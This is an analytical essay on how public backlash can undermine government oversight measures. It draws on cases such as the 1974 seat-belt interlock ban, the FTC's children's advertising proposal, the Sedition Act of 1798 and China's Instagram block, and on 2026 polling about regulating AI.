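# Public backlash against oversight measures and how it can undermine them

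## What a backlash against oversight is

People sometimes resist government oversight of the newspapers, courts, firms and trades they work in or depend on. Their resistance can fail, win a few amendments, or leave the government with less power than it had before it acted. In October 1974 the US Congress outlawed a seat-belt device that a federal agency had ordered into every new car only fourteen months earlier, and the same law stopped the agency from requiring some less intrusive ones. A tough law on artificial intelligence (AI) might likewise provoke enough resistance to leave AI companies less supervised than a mild law would have.

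An oversight measure is a law, order or arrangement that a government uses to restrict or monitor an institution, a firm or a trade. A restriction forbids conduct or makes it conditional on approval. Monitoring requires information, inspection or access without limiting the conduct. For example, a rule that cars must have a certain device before they leave the factory is a restriction, while a rule that carmakers must report defects is monitoring.

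A backlash is widely noticed resistance set off by a change in policy or an attempted change. This definition comes from Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University. His earlier definition, in *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019), also required that the resistance weaken the policy's supporters and make the policy less likely to take root and expand. Under that definition, a backlash always damages the policy. The later one doesn't assume damage, so one can ask how often it happens.

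Patashnik distinguishes electoral, organizational and public backlashes. In an electoral backlash, voters punish the officials responsible. In an organizational backlash, unions, trade associations or advocacy groups lead the opposition, as American unions and environmentalists did against the North American Free Trade Agreement. In a public backlash, ordinary people protest, complain or refuse to comply, as some did with Covid-19 restrictions. The forms overlap, and Patashnik finds few episodes that were wholly spontaneous or wholly contrived. In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) traces backlashes to policies that impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to.

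SoRelle (2025), in a review of *Countermobilization*, thinks this definition may be too broad. Political scientists already expect groups that stand to lose money from a policy to fight it, and she doubts that calling such a fight a backlash adds anything. She suggests keeping the word for people who fear a loss of status. That would make the concept clearer, but the broad definition is better for studying oversight, because firms under a new rule mostly stand to lose money or freedom of action. Its weakness is that it doesn't say how many people must notice a reaction for it to be "widely noticed".

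The word is also neutral. Patashnik argues that some backlashes hold officials accountable by penalizing politicians who have strayed from what ordinary people want. Others lead officials to abandon worthwhile projects or weaken basic rights, through what he calls self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects erode the support it needs. His worst American case is the white supremacist violence and organizing that followed the first Reconstruction, when formerly enslaved people had begun to vote. It left the former Confederate states with almost no Black voters or officeholders.

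To see how common backlashes are, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that dealt with domestic policy and used the word "backlash". The highest counts were in 1964 (171 articles), 1966 (131), 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights; by the 2010s they covered health care, trade, immigration and many other issues. Most of the backlashes were conservative. The count is a rough measure, and Patashnik himself calls it only an indicator. It tracks one newspaper's use of one word, so a change in journalists' vocabulary would look like a change in politics, and it counts each article about the same dispute separately. It also omits policies that provoked no backlash, so it cannot show what share of new policies provoke one. Patashnik's book examines some of these omitted cases, including the savings and loan bailout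 and the extension of welfare benefits to people with drug convictions.

### What looks like a backlash and is not

Ordinary lobbying goes on before, during and after every rule, mostly out of public sight, and it can wear an agency down. Carmakers contested even minor federal safety standards for years, and one executive reportedly explained that small fights kept the regulators from reaching the large ones.

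Quiet evasion is also distinct from backlash. A driver who disconnects a safety device defeats the rule in his own car, but he doesn't tell the legislature that he objects to it. Evasion can make a measure useless while it remains law, whereas a backlash can remove a measure that was working.

A routine change of government may also end a measure. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 on a promise of deregulation, and his administration soon rescinded a rule on automatic crash protection in cars. If voters chose him for other reasons, the rule could have ended because its sponsors lost office, without any backlash against it. Backlash and routine turnover are hard to tell apart in practice, especially in this case, because car regulation was one of Reagan's targets.

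The likeliest confusion is with thermostatic opinion, the tendency of the public to want less of a policy as more of it arrives, and more as it recedes. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, gave the idea its standard form:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers (in practice, the level the median citizen prefers), P is the actual level, and R is the relative preference, or how much more or less policy people want than they have. Over time, the change in R equals the change in P* minus the change in P. This only requires people to sense that there is too little or too much policy, not to have an exact figure in mind.

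Suppose one could score the strictness of oversight from 0 to 100.

| Situation | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new law | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| After a moderate law | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| After a law stricter than the public prefers | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| The same strict law, after people sour on oversight itself | 35 | 75 | −40 |

Demand for more oversight drops by three quarters between the first row and the second, even though nobody has changed their mind. A pollster would record falling support for "more regulation" when people had received most of what they asked for. In the third row the public does want less oversight, but only down to 60, which is still 20 points above the start. The thermostat alone therefore cannot leave oversight lower than it would have been without the law. That would require either a fall in P*, as in the last row, or organized opponents pushing policy below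 what the public prefers. The equation has no term for these opponents.

Wlezien tested the model on US federal spending, using annual surveys that asked whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on defense and five social programs. Preferences for more spending fell when appropriations rose, both for defense and across the social programs. He expected this only where policy is clearly defined and salient to the public. Budgets are unusually clearly defined because they are annual figures. Rules on an industry can't be measured in a common unit, so applying the model to oversight is an extrapolation.

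### Hostility to AI and hostility to overseeing it

An "AI backlash" can mean anger at the technology or anger at attempts to control it, and the two push policy in opposite directions. In the United States in 2026, the first was common and usually came with a demand for more oversight. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll, reports that 40% of respondents felt more anxious than hopeful about AI and 27% felt more hopeful than anxious. Two thirds wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

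Other pollsters found similar views. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, which reports an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view shared by majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a September poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% of adults judged the pace too fast and 8% too slow. Few people want the technology stopped, though. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted slower development but still thought the country had to compete with China.

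Distrust of the overseer is a separate attitude. In May 2026 two thirds of Americans told CBS News (2026) that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. In the September poll that Labow described, 39% trusted neither party to handle the subject well. People who answer this way may still want oversight, and Navigator's respondents preferred oversight by independent experts (48%) to oversight by a new federal agency (33%). But distrust could leave a measure with few defenders if it later came under attack.

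All the questions about "more" or "too little" regulation measure R in Wlezien's equation, the gap between what people want (P*) and what they think they have. We can learn little about P* itself from the answers. If Congress passed a substantial AI law, the 66% should shrink, and that alone would not be a sign of a backlash.

### The argument in four premises

The backlash argument is the claim that an oversight measure can defeat its own purpose by way of the opposition it arouses. It has four premises:

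1. The measure causes a loss that some people feel.
2. Those people organize and gain allies.
3. Officials give way.
4. Less oversight remains than a milder measure, a later one or none at all would have left.

Complaints, refusals and lost revenue are evidence for the first premise. The loss may be money or the choice that the rule took away. People can resent losing a choice even if they lose nothing else, a motive psychologists call reactance. The premise fails if the people under the measure barely notice it, or if only professional campaigners complain.

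Signs of the second condition, organized opposition, include new groups, new money, and support from people the measure does not affect. The condition is easier to meet when a few parties each lose a lot from the measure and many people each gain a little. Scattered complaints count against it, as does a defense of the measure that is better organized than the attack.

The third premise requires a repeal, an amendment, a delay or a halt in enforcement, and some sign that opposition was the reason. Officials also take these steps for other reasons, such as a court striking down a rule or a cheaper method becoming available.

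Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. The first three can all be true of a law that loses half its provisions and still leaves more oversight than there was before, in which case its drafters did well to ask for a lot. The fourth premise compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can instead look at the level of oversight before the measure, what happened in similar places that chose a milder one, and how long oversight takes to recover. A lasting drop below the starting level is good evidence for the premise, and a rebound within a few years is good evidence against it.

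Advice against a measure because of backlash is sound only if all four premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%.

### The seat-belt interlock

The device Congress outlawed in 1974 was the ignition interlock, and its history illustrates all four premises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US car safety standards, wanted "passive" protection, such as airbags, that works without any action by the driver. From January 1972 carmakers could install either passive protection or a warning light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front sat unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Then a court threw out most of the passive-protection rule over its testing method but left the interlock in place. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst describe this sequence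 as presumably unintended in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. NHTSA required interlocks from August 1973 as a stopgap. The car would start only if the driver had sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it more than four inches from its stowed position.

The ignition interlock on 1974 cars raised seat belt use at first. In studies collected in the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), observers in six metropolitan areas found 59% of drivers belted in 1974 models, against 28% in 1973 models with only a buzzer. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had run just one trial beforehand, in rental cars, and a third of the drivers in each test group had said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Many car owners later did disconnect it, and belt use slipped.

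The loss was real and people felt it, but the second premise fits less neatly. Mashaw told Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's removal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. That is a scholar's remark in an interview, with no published count behind it, but nobody disputes that there were many complaints. They came from car buyers across the country, each with a small grievance, who found an ally in Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire congressman. His bill to ban the device passed the House overwhelmingly, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974). The backlash needed little organization because the device irritated drivers of new cars every day.

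Congress gave way and banned the requirement, even though safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year. About 56,000 people were dying annually on American roads at the time. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford called the device "intensely unpopular" and an "unacceptable governmental intrusion", but still urged everyone to buckle up.

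The backlash reduced oversight of seat belts in the short run. The new law also barred NHTSA from requiring any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, which left the agency with less authority than it had used in 1972. The replacement, a light and chime of four to eight seconds, had no measurable effect. In a study of rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with it wore lap and shoulder belts, against 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The old one-minute buzzer had done little in private cars either, so the limit reduced NHTSA's authority more than it reduced belt use. Yet the same statute strengthened NHTSA's power over defective cars by requiring free repairs, giving the agency subpoena power and tightening firms' duty to report. Drivers had revolted against a restriction on themselves but did not object to closer monitoring of carmakers.

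The agency then brought no major new standard into effect until 1986. The interlock may have contributed to this retreat, but Mashaw and Harfst attribute it more to the courts, where NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978.

Seat belt rules later returned through state law. After the Supreme Court blocked the Reagan administration's attempt to drop the requirement for passive protection, such as airbags, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole decided in 1984 to phase it in. The requirement might lapse, however, if state belt laws covered two thirds of the population by April 1989. Carmakers, who had fought federal standards for years, now lobbied state legislatures to require belt use. These laws also met resistance, and a Michigan legislator who sponsored one received letters comparing him to Hitler. The states didn't reach Dole's threshold in time, so airbags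 came as well, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93% of the population. Belt use rose from the teens in the 1970s to 75% in 2002.

The interlock supports the fourth premise if judged in 1975, but mostly does not if judged in 1992, because by then drivers faced fines for not wearing seat belts and their cars had airbags too. The backlash caused a delay of ten years or more, which meant many more road deaths, and the permanent loss of one tool. Congress has since dropped the limit on buzzers, but as of November 2024, *49 U.S.C. § 30124* still forbade any federal standard that requires an interlock.

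## Why the people and firms under a restriction organize against it

The ignition interlock slightly annoyed millions of drivers. Most restrictions fall on a much smaller number of firms, and each firm loses more. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes organize more readily than large groups with small ones.

When a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including members who paid nothing, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. A member still gains by paying for the whole campaign alone if that member's share of the benefit is worth more than the campaign costs. This can happen in a small group, but in a group of millions each share is too small, and nobody notices who failed to contribute. Olson thought such large groups would organize only if someone compelled people to join or offered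 members something outsiders couldn't have, such as insurance or a professional journal. Their lobbying is then a by-product of an organization that people joined for other reasons.

Suppose a rule costs each of ten firms $50 million and gives each of 100 million people $10. The people gain $1 billion in total and the firms lose $500 million, so the country is $500 million better off. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign by either side shifts the rule's chance of adoption by 30 percentage points, and that smaller sums have proportionally smaller effects.

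| | Ten firms | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of each member | $50 million | $10 |
| Value of the campaign to the group | $150 million | $300 million |
| Value of the campaign to each member | $15 million | $3 |
| Equal share of the campaign's cost | $1 million | 10 cents |
| What paying that share gains the member who pays it | $1.5 million | three millionths of a cent |

Only the firms will run a campaign, even though the people would get back $30 for every dollar spent and the firms only $15. A single firm would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. A person who contributes ten cents gets almost nothing back for it, and just finding out what the rule says would take more than $10 worth of time. The ten firms can also see which of them isn't paying, and they probably already have a trade association.

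How concentrated the loss is matters more here than its total size. If the same $500 million were spread over 10,000 firms at $50,000 each, a firm would gain about $1.50 from paying its $1,000 share of the campaign, and by this arithmetic the firms would be nearly as helpless as the public.

Americans won many laws against concentrated industries in the 1960s and 1970s, including laws on car safety and clean air, even though the theory, taken literally, implies that the public should almost never win one. The political scientist James Q. Wilson accounted for these laws in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits.

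| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's term | What tends to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Spread out | Majoritarian politics | Few groups organize, and general opinion decides | The antitrust law of 1890 |
| Spread out | Concentrated | Client politics | The beneficiaries quietly get what they want | Federal protection of airlines from competition |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Two organized sides fight | Workplace safety rules |
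| Concentrated | Spread out | Entrepreneurial politics | The losers organize, and the law passes only if someone rouses the public | Car safety standards |

Most restrictions on an industry belong in the last row. The "entrepreneur" is someone like Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who turned car safety into a national scandal. Public anger fades within a year or two, but the firms' costs recur for as long as the rule lasts, which helps to explain why such laws are vulnerable to a backlash after they pass. Wilson's categories also depend on the costs and benefits people perceive, so opponents can gain by changing what people think a rule is about.

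### Reactance

Financial interest, which drives the firms in Olson's account, can't explain why people resist rules that cost them nothing. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something become motivated to recover that freedom when someone removes or threatens it. The motive grows with the importance of the freedom and the seriousness of the threat. People may do the forbidden thing anyway, resent whoever forbade it, or want it more. In an experiment that Brehm and colleagues published the same year, people who learned they couldn't choose a certain record as a gift then rated it much more desirable.

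Other psychologists have found nearly the opposite, that people stuck with a situation persuade themselves it is a good one. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that certainty determines which of the two happens, and reported two online experiments.

In the first, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

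Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favorably (a standardized effect of 0.26, p = .04). Students who thought it still needed a vote viewed them less favorably, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (−0.18, p = .06). Both effects were about 0.4 in size among frequent drivers (p = .02 for each) and absent among students who seldom drove.

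The students might have inferred that a law with no opponents must be good. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues gave 258 US residents a story set in either the United States or India. The story said that a ban on using a phone while driving was certain, said that officials had a "quite small" or "reasonable" chance of rejecting it, or didn't mention a ban. Compared with Americans who read about no ban, those who read that a ban at home was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might reject it said it mattered more, regardless of which chance the story gave. The stories about India produced no significant differences, although they contained the same hints about whether the ban was a good idea.

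Laurin argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With* that wanting the restricted thing more gives people the energy to fight for it, which is useful only if they might win. *Response to restrictive policies*, a 2013 follow-up by Laurin, Kay and colleagues, reports that people reacted favorably to a restrictive policy when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when someone did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

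If these results hold in politics, a restriction is most exposed to opposition between its announcement and when people stop believing that anyone can reverse it. A government that announces a ban, consults on it for two years and then leaves it to a close vote keeps people uncertain the whole time. The experiments varied whether a rule would come but not how soon, so a rule with a distant but fixed starting date might still count as certain, and firms could use the wait to adapt. Acting quickly may not prevent opposition either, because Laurin and colleagues suspect that some restrictions are too sudden or too abhorrent for people to rationalize, even when they are certain.

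The experiments were small, with only about 25 to 30 people in each group, and several results are close to the threshold of significance, so the true effects may well be smaller. Participants also gave their opinions minutes after reading a short text, and none had to write to a legislator or spend money. Outside the laboratory, few laws look permanent. People resented the interlock even though it was already in their cars, perhaps because they could disconnect it and Congress could repeal the requirement.

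Financial incentives are enough to explain why firms would fight a pending rule harder than a settled one. In the worked example, the campaign was worth $15 million to each firm because it could change the outcome, and it would be worth nothing against a rule that was sure to stand. This pattern among firms is therefore weak evidence of reactance. The experiments are more informative about drivers, readers, patients and other individuals whose own habits a rule would change.

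### The Federal Trade Commission and children's television

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, never issued a final rule on television advertising to children. Westen (2006), who was in charge of developing the agency's 1978 proposal, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that it acquired a reputation as the most radical any agency had conceived. The FTC wanted to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that commercials are meant to sell them something. For children of roughly eight to eleven, according to Westen, it wanted to ban advertisements for highly sugared products that endanger teeth.

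The FTC's proposal would have imposed costs on broadcasters, advertisers, and makers of cereal, candy and toys to benefit millions of children, who don't vote. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, still thought the proposal was fairly safe. He had spent fourteen years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, and he expected members of Congress to hesitate before siding with "junk food" advertisers against children's health. In *Stoning the National Nanny*, a lecture on what happened next, Pertschuk (1981) calls this misjudgment especially galling to confess. His account is partisan and openly hostile to the lobbyists, but frank about his own mistakes.

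An editorial in the *Washington Post* upset Pertschuk's calculation. The *Post* agreed that few parents would object to children eating less sugar, but called the remedy "a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny". Pertschuk thought the damage was severe because the *Post* was a liberal paper, so members of Congress could see that attacking the agency carried little risk. The FTC also lost its best argument, that it was helping parents against advertisers, because it now seemed to be trying to replace parents.

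The industries raised $16 million to fight the proposal, according to a *Washington Star* report that Pertschuk cites. Their coordinator, the lobbyist Tom Boggs, told Pertschuk he was about to meet representatives of 32 companies and associations. Split evenly among those 32, the money would have come to $500,000 each, a modest sum for a cereal maker or a television network whose advertising was at stake. The FTC's team for dealing with Congress had six members, including Pertschuk and an intern, and a criminal statute barred the agency from spending its appropriations on direct lobbying.

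The proposal also had a legal weakness. Mnookin and Foote (1980), writing in *The Public Interest*, pointed out that the agency relied mainly on its power over "unfair" practices, which had few precedents, when it could have used the narrower and better-established idea of deception. The plan therefore depended on one broad power that Congress could take away.

Meanwhile, the FTC's hearings produced 60,000 pages of expert testimony and another 6,000 pages of oral testimony, according to CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017). The industries could fight the agency in Congress even if they lost the argument at the hearings, because Congress had to renew the FTC's authorization every three years. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) calls this requirement the agency's Achilles' heel. Opponents could attach whatever conditions they liked to the renewal bill.

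Members of Congress mostly heard from critics of the FTC. Senator John Danforth of Missouri said he heard complaints about the agency at every Kiwanis or Rotary lunch he attended. Joe Early, a congressman from Worcester, Massachusetts, demanded to know what it had ever done for the citizens of Worcester, and Pertschuk couldn't think of an answer. His staff then sent for three days of the local newspaper and found fifteen advertisements that reflected the agency's work, such as discounts on Levi's jeans that the manufacturer's pricing policy had once prevented. People in Worcester had been saving money without knowing that the agency had helped. Early was pleased with the letter listing the advertisements, and within a year he was praising the agency. But winning this one vote took months of effort, and benefits spread across many people are rarely so easy to point to.

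In the fall of 1979 the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings on the FTC, and firms from other industries under investigation brought their own grievances. The industry witnesses objected to proposals and pending cases, and Pertschuk observed that none of them criticized a rule the agency had completed. That is what one would expect if people fight hardest while they can still win.

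Labor unions, consumer groups and organizations of older people lobbied for the FTC. Nearly a hundred newspapers ran editorials against Congress, and the television program *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment that made the senators look subservient to the lobbyists. President Jimmy Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency. On April 24, 1980, he told the congressional negotiators what he would refuse to sign, and they dropped some of their demands.

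The compromise became law on May 28 as the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*. The act suspended the FTC's power to make rules against advertising that was unfair but not deceptive, so the agency could continue its work on children's advertising only where it could show deception. The act also let Congress veto any FTC rule by a vote of both houses. The agency could begin studies of the insurance industry only if one of its two oversight committees asked for them, and it lost a case it had brought over the Formica trademark. Senator Robert Packwood, a Republican who had tried to save the children's advertising proceeding, predicted "a generation of kids with rotten teeth and cancerous lungs". The following year the FTC's staff reported finding substantial evidence that children's advertising was deceptive but no workable remedy, and the Commission closed the proceeding.

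The FTC therefore ended up with less power over children's advertising than it had before it made the proposal. It is harder to say how much of this the proposal caused. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott wrote that the proposal provoked the first wave of reaction in Congress. Riegel describes "a major backlash movement" by many industries, each with its own complaint. Pertschuk thinks the antiregulatory mood would have overtaken the agency no matter how well it had courted Congress. Congress plainly took away the unfairness power in response to the advertising proposal. The insurance and trademark provisions responded to other industries' complaints, and Congress might have passed them anyway.

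### Heavy losses without a backlash

People can also lose a great deal and still fail to mount an effective backlash. In an interview for Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), Patashnik said that a backlash needs a motive, the means to act on it (money and knowledge of how politics works) and outside allies who amplify the grievance. SoRelle notes that these conditions resemble those the sociologist Sidney Tarrow gave for protest movements, and that the American political system helps people who lose from a policy by giving them several places to look for a sympathetic official.

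Patashnik's first example of a missing backlash is the dismissal of the air traffic controllers. Firing strikers isn't an oversight measure, but few government actions have harmed a group so much so quickly. About 13,000 controllers went on strike on August 3, 1981, for higher pay, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. He then fired more than 11,000 of them and barred the government from ever rehiring them, though the ban ended after twelve years, as the Pew Research Center's *In Showdown with Air Traffic Controllers, the Public Sided with Reagan* (2011) recounts.

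The air traffic controllers had a motive to organize, but the government moved at once to take away their means of doing so. According to Smollett's *A Blank Check for Reagan*, the government asked a court to impound the union's $3.5 million strike fund, judges imposed fines of more than $1 million a day, and marshals took some local leaders to jail. By the end of October, a federal board had stripped the union of its right to represent controllers.

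The controllers also had few allies. The airline pilots' union didn't support the strike, and its members kept flying. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, left each member union to decide for itself, although its president walked a picket line. In a Gallup poll that August, 59% of the public approved of Reagan's handling of the strike and 30% disapproved. Even among union members, 49% sided with him. Two reasons for siding with Reagan recur in the letters and polls that Smollett collected. The first was that the strike was illegal and controllers had sworn an oath not to join one; 68% of the public thought they should have no right to strike. The second was that controllers earned about $33,000 a year on average, against $21,452 for federal workers in general.

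The dismissals seem to have discouraged others from resisting. *The PATCO Strike, Reagan and the Roots of Labor's Decline*, a review in the magazine In These Times of the historian Joseph McCartin's book on the strike, reports that strikes by public employees then fell drastically. Hertel-Fernandez argues in *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* that politicians sometimes design policies to weaken their rivals politically, and gives the example of conservative campaigns against public-sector unions. A harsh measure can therefore leave its opponents less able to organize. Regulators can make only limited use of this, though, because a cereal company subject to an advertising rule still has its money, lawyers and allies in Congress.

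The savings and loan bailout of 1989 gave taxpayers little motive to organize against it. It cost them more than $100 billion, but this was only a few hundred dollars per American, paid through general taxation over many years. Olson's argument about small individual losses favors the government here, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Wall Street bailouts of the 2008 financial crisis also spread their costs across taxpayers, and Patashnik counts the populist reaction to them as a backlash. Small individual losses make a backlash less likely, but one can still happen if politicians can give people someone to blame.

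Funeral directors had few allies, but they had the motive and means to fight a rule from the same FTC that tried to restrict children's advertising. The agency wanted funeral homes to give customers an itemized price list and to stop misleading them, for example by claiming that the law required a casket for a cremation. Funeral directors ran thousands of small businesses, which by Olson's reasoning should have struggled to organize. But they belonged to every local club, and one congressman told Pertschuk that a funeral director had been his campaign treasurer for ten years. In October 1979 the House voted two to one to block the rule.

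Pertschuk reports that after that vote the US Chamber of Commerce declined to take up the funeral directors' cause and the press was unanimous against them. Older people, who already had organizations formed for other purposes, began writing to Congress. The rule was hard to ridicule because funeral homes could still sell whatever they liked as long as they were honest about the price. The 1980 negotiators left the rule essentially unchanged, and it took effect in 1984.

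## Restrictions on the press and the attention they attract

Unlike a rule about cars or funerals, a restriction on information can fail because people learn from the fight over it that the information exists. Censorship backfire is an increase in attention or access to material caused by an attempt to suppress it. Its popular name, the Streisand effect, comes from a private lawsuit in February 2003, when the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online archive of the California coast included a picture of her house. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report six downloads of the picture before the lawsuit, two of them by her own lawyers. Within a month of the publicity there were more than 420,000. The effect is much older than the internet. Tacitus remarked that Romans eagerly read the writings Nero had banned and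 forgot them once they were easy to get.

A restriction backfires in several steps, and the process can stop at any of them. People have to notice the restriction. They then infer that the material matters, since few people would go to such trouble over something trivial. The essay *Exploring the Streisand Effect* adds that censorship is interesting in itself and that it offends people, which is close to reactance. Next, people look for the material, and there must be a copy they can reach. Some of them find a source, such as an illegal bookshop or software, that also gives access to other forbidden material. This last step doesn't depend on anger or curiosity, because someone who only wants the next novel by a banned author may find the illegal bookshop and then notice the other books it sells.

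A ban can bring a book thousands of new readers and still leave the censor with all his powers, so increased attention alone doesn't show that backlash undermines oversight. One also has to ask whether officials gave way and how much control they had afterward.

### The Sedition Act of 1798

The US Congress passed the Sedition Act in July 1798, when war with France seemed likely. President John Adams's party, the Federalists, held the majority. The opposition, who called themselves Republicans (not today's party of that name), supported Vice President Thomas Jefferson. The Act made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president, but not the vice president. It was set to expire on March 3, 1801, the day before the next presidential inauguration, as The New York Review of Books points out.

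The Act was milder on paper than the older common law of seditious libel, because it let defendants plead that what they had written was true and let juries decide whether the law applied to the case. Neither provision helped much in practice. Most of the statements in the indictments were opinions, which nobody could prove true. When James Callender stood trial for a pamphlet against Adams, the indictment cited twenty passages, and the judge, Samuel Chase, demanded that each piece of evidence address all of them.

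Ragsdale (2005), in *The Sedition Act Trials*, counts at least 26 people prosecuted in federal courts between 1798 and 1801, all of them political opponents of Adams. One was a New Jersey man who had drunkenly jeered at the president, but most of the well-known defendants were editors and writers. Keyser (2020), in *Prosecuting the Sedition Act*, an abridgment of research by the legal historian Wendell Bird, describes waves of prosecutions. Even before the Act took effect, prosecutors used the common law against the leading Republican editors in Philadelphia and New York. A second wave began in mid-1799, in time for trials before the 1800 election, and included four more editors and a state legislator, Jedidiah Peck, who had circulated petitions against the Act. In the spring of 1800, the Supreme Court justice Chase went looking for sedition as he traveled his circuit to preside over trials.

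The most famous defendant was Matthew Lyon, a congressman from Vermont, who had accused the administration of "an unbounded thirst for ridiculous pomp". In October 1798 a jury convicted him within an hour, and he received four months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Vermont voters reelected him while he was still there, and he survived a Federalist attempt to expel him from the House. Callender, whom Chase sentenced to nine months, wrote editorials for Jefferson's campaign from the Richmond jail. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia (2009), the printers and editors on trial became folk heroes.

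Ragsdale writes that the number of opposition Republican newspapers grew sharply while the Act was in force. Teaching American History's *Sedition Act of 1798* puts the Republican share of American newspapers at 16% in 1795, 28% in 1798 and 40% after the Act passed. The share was already rising by about four points a year before the Act and, if the last figure is for 1800, rose by about six points a year afterward. The Act may have sped up the growth, but three figures are too few to show that it did, especially since the approaching election would also have drawn new party papers into business.

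Jefferson beat Adams in 1800, and the Federalists never regained the presidency. Ragsdale attributes much of Jefferson's victory to the Sedition Act, because the new Republican papers helped mobilize his voters. Teaching American History attributes it only partly to the Act, since Americans were also angry about high taxes, a treaty that seemed to favor Britain, and the undeclared naval war with France. Adams lost by only 73 electoral votes to 65, so any one of these grievances could have been decisive, and we can't tell from the result how much the Act mattered.

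Historians have also had to revise the number of prosecutions. For decades, most repeated James Morton Smith's 1956 count of fourteen under the Sedition Act and three under the common law. *New Light on the Sedition Act of 1798* (Bird, 2016) reports more than twice as many, based on the handwritten papers of Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state who directed the prosecutions, and the court records of Fries's Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. A review by FIRE, a free speech organization, says Bird's later book raises the number of defendants from 14 to 126, partly because some indictments named many people at once. The famous trials made heroes of a few writers, but many of the other defendants drew so little lasting notice that historians overlooked them for two centuries.

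The Federalists never gave way, but they lost office, the Act expired on schedule, and Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it. In 1812 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts couldn't try common-law crimes, so the federal government also lost the power it had used to prosecute editors just before the Act took effect. This fits the fourth premise better than the seat-belt interlock does, although the 1812 ruling was about the courts' jurisdiction and can't be attributed simply to public anger. States could still prosecute editors. Jefferson himself, stung by Federalist newspapers, suggested a few selected prosecutions in state courts, and such cases didn't entirely disappear until the 1830s.

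### China's block on Instagram

On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. Observers thought it wanted to keep out pictures of police using tear gas. In a 2018 study, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used the block to test the last step in the process above, that people who learn to get around a new restriction can then reach everything that was already blocked. They call this the gateway effect.

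Reaching a blocked site from China requires a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a computer abroad. Few people bothered to use one. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that about 160,000 people a day posted on Twitter from the mainland, where the government had blocked it since 2009. That was 0.026% of mainland internet users, compared with 1.7% of those in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked.

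Some Instagram users attach their location to their posts, so Hobbs and Roberts could see who was still posting from inside China after the block, and must therefore have been using a VPN or similar tool. They collected 419,279 location-tagged posts from China from September and October 2014. The average number of people posting each day in this sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376 after the block. Instagram thus lost nearly half its users there and attracted no new ones, so there was no Streisand effect. But the 53% who stayed had to get around the firewall, and Hobbs and Roberts estimated that there were very roughly 8 to 16 million such users nationwide.

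Many of them seem to have learned how that same day. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that users of one discussion forum at one point posted several new VPN tutorials every minute.

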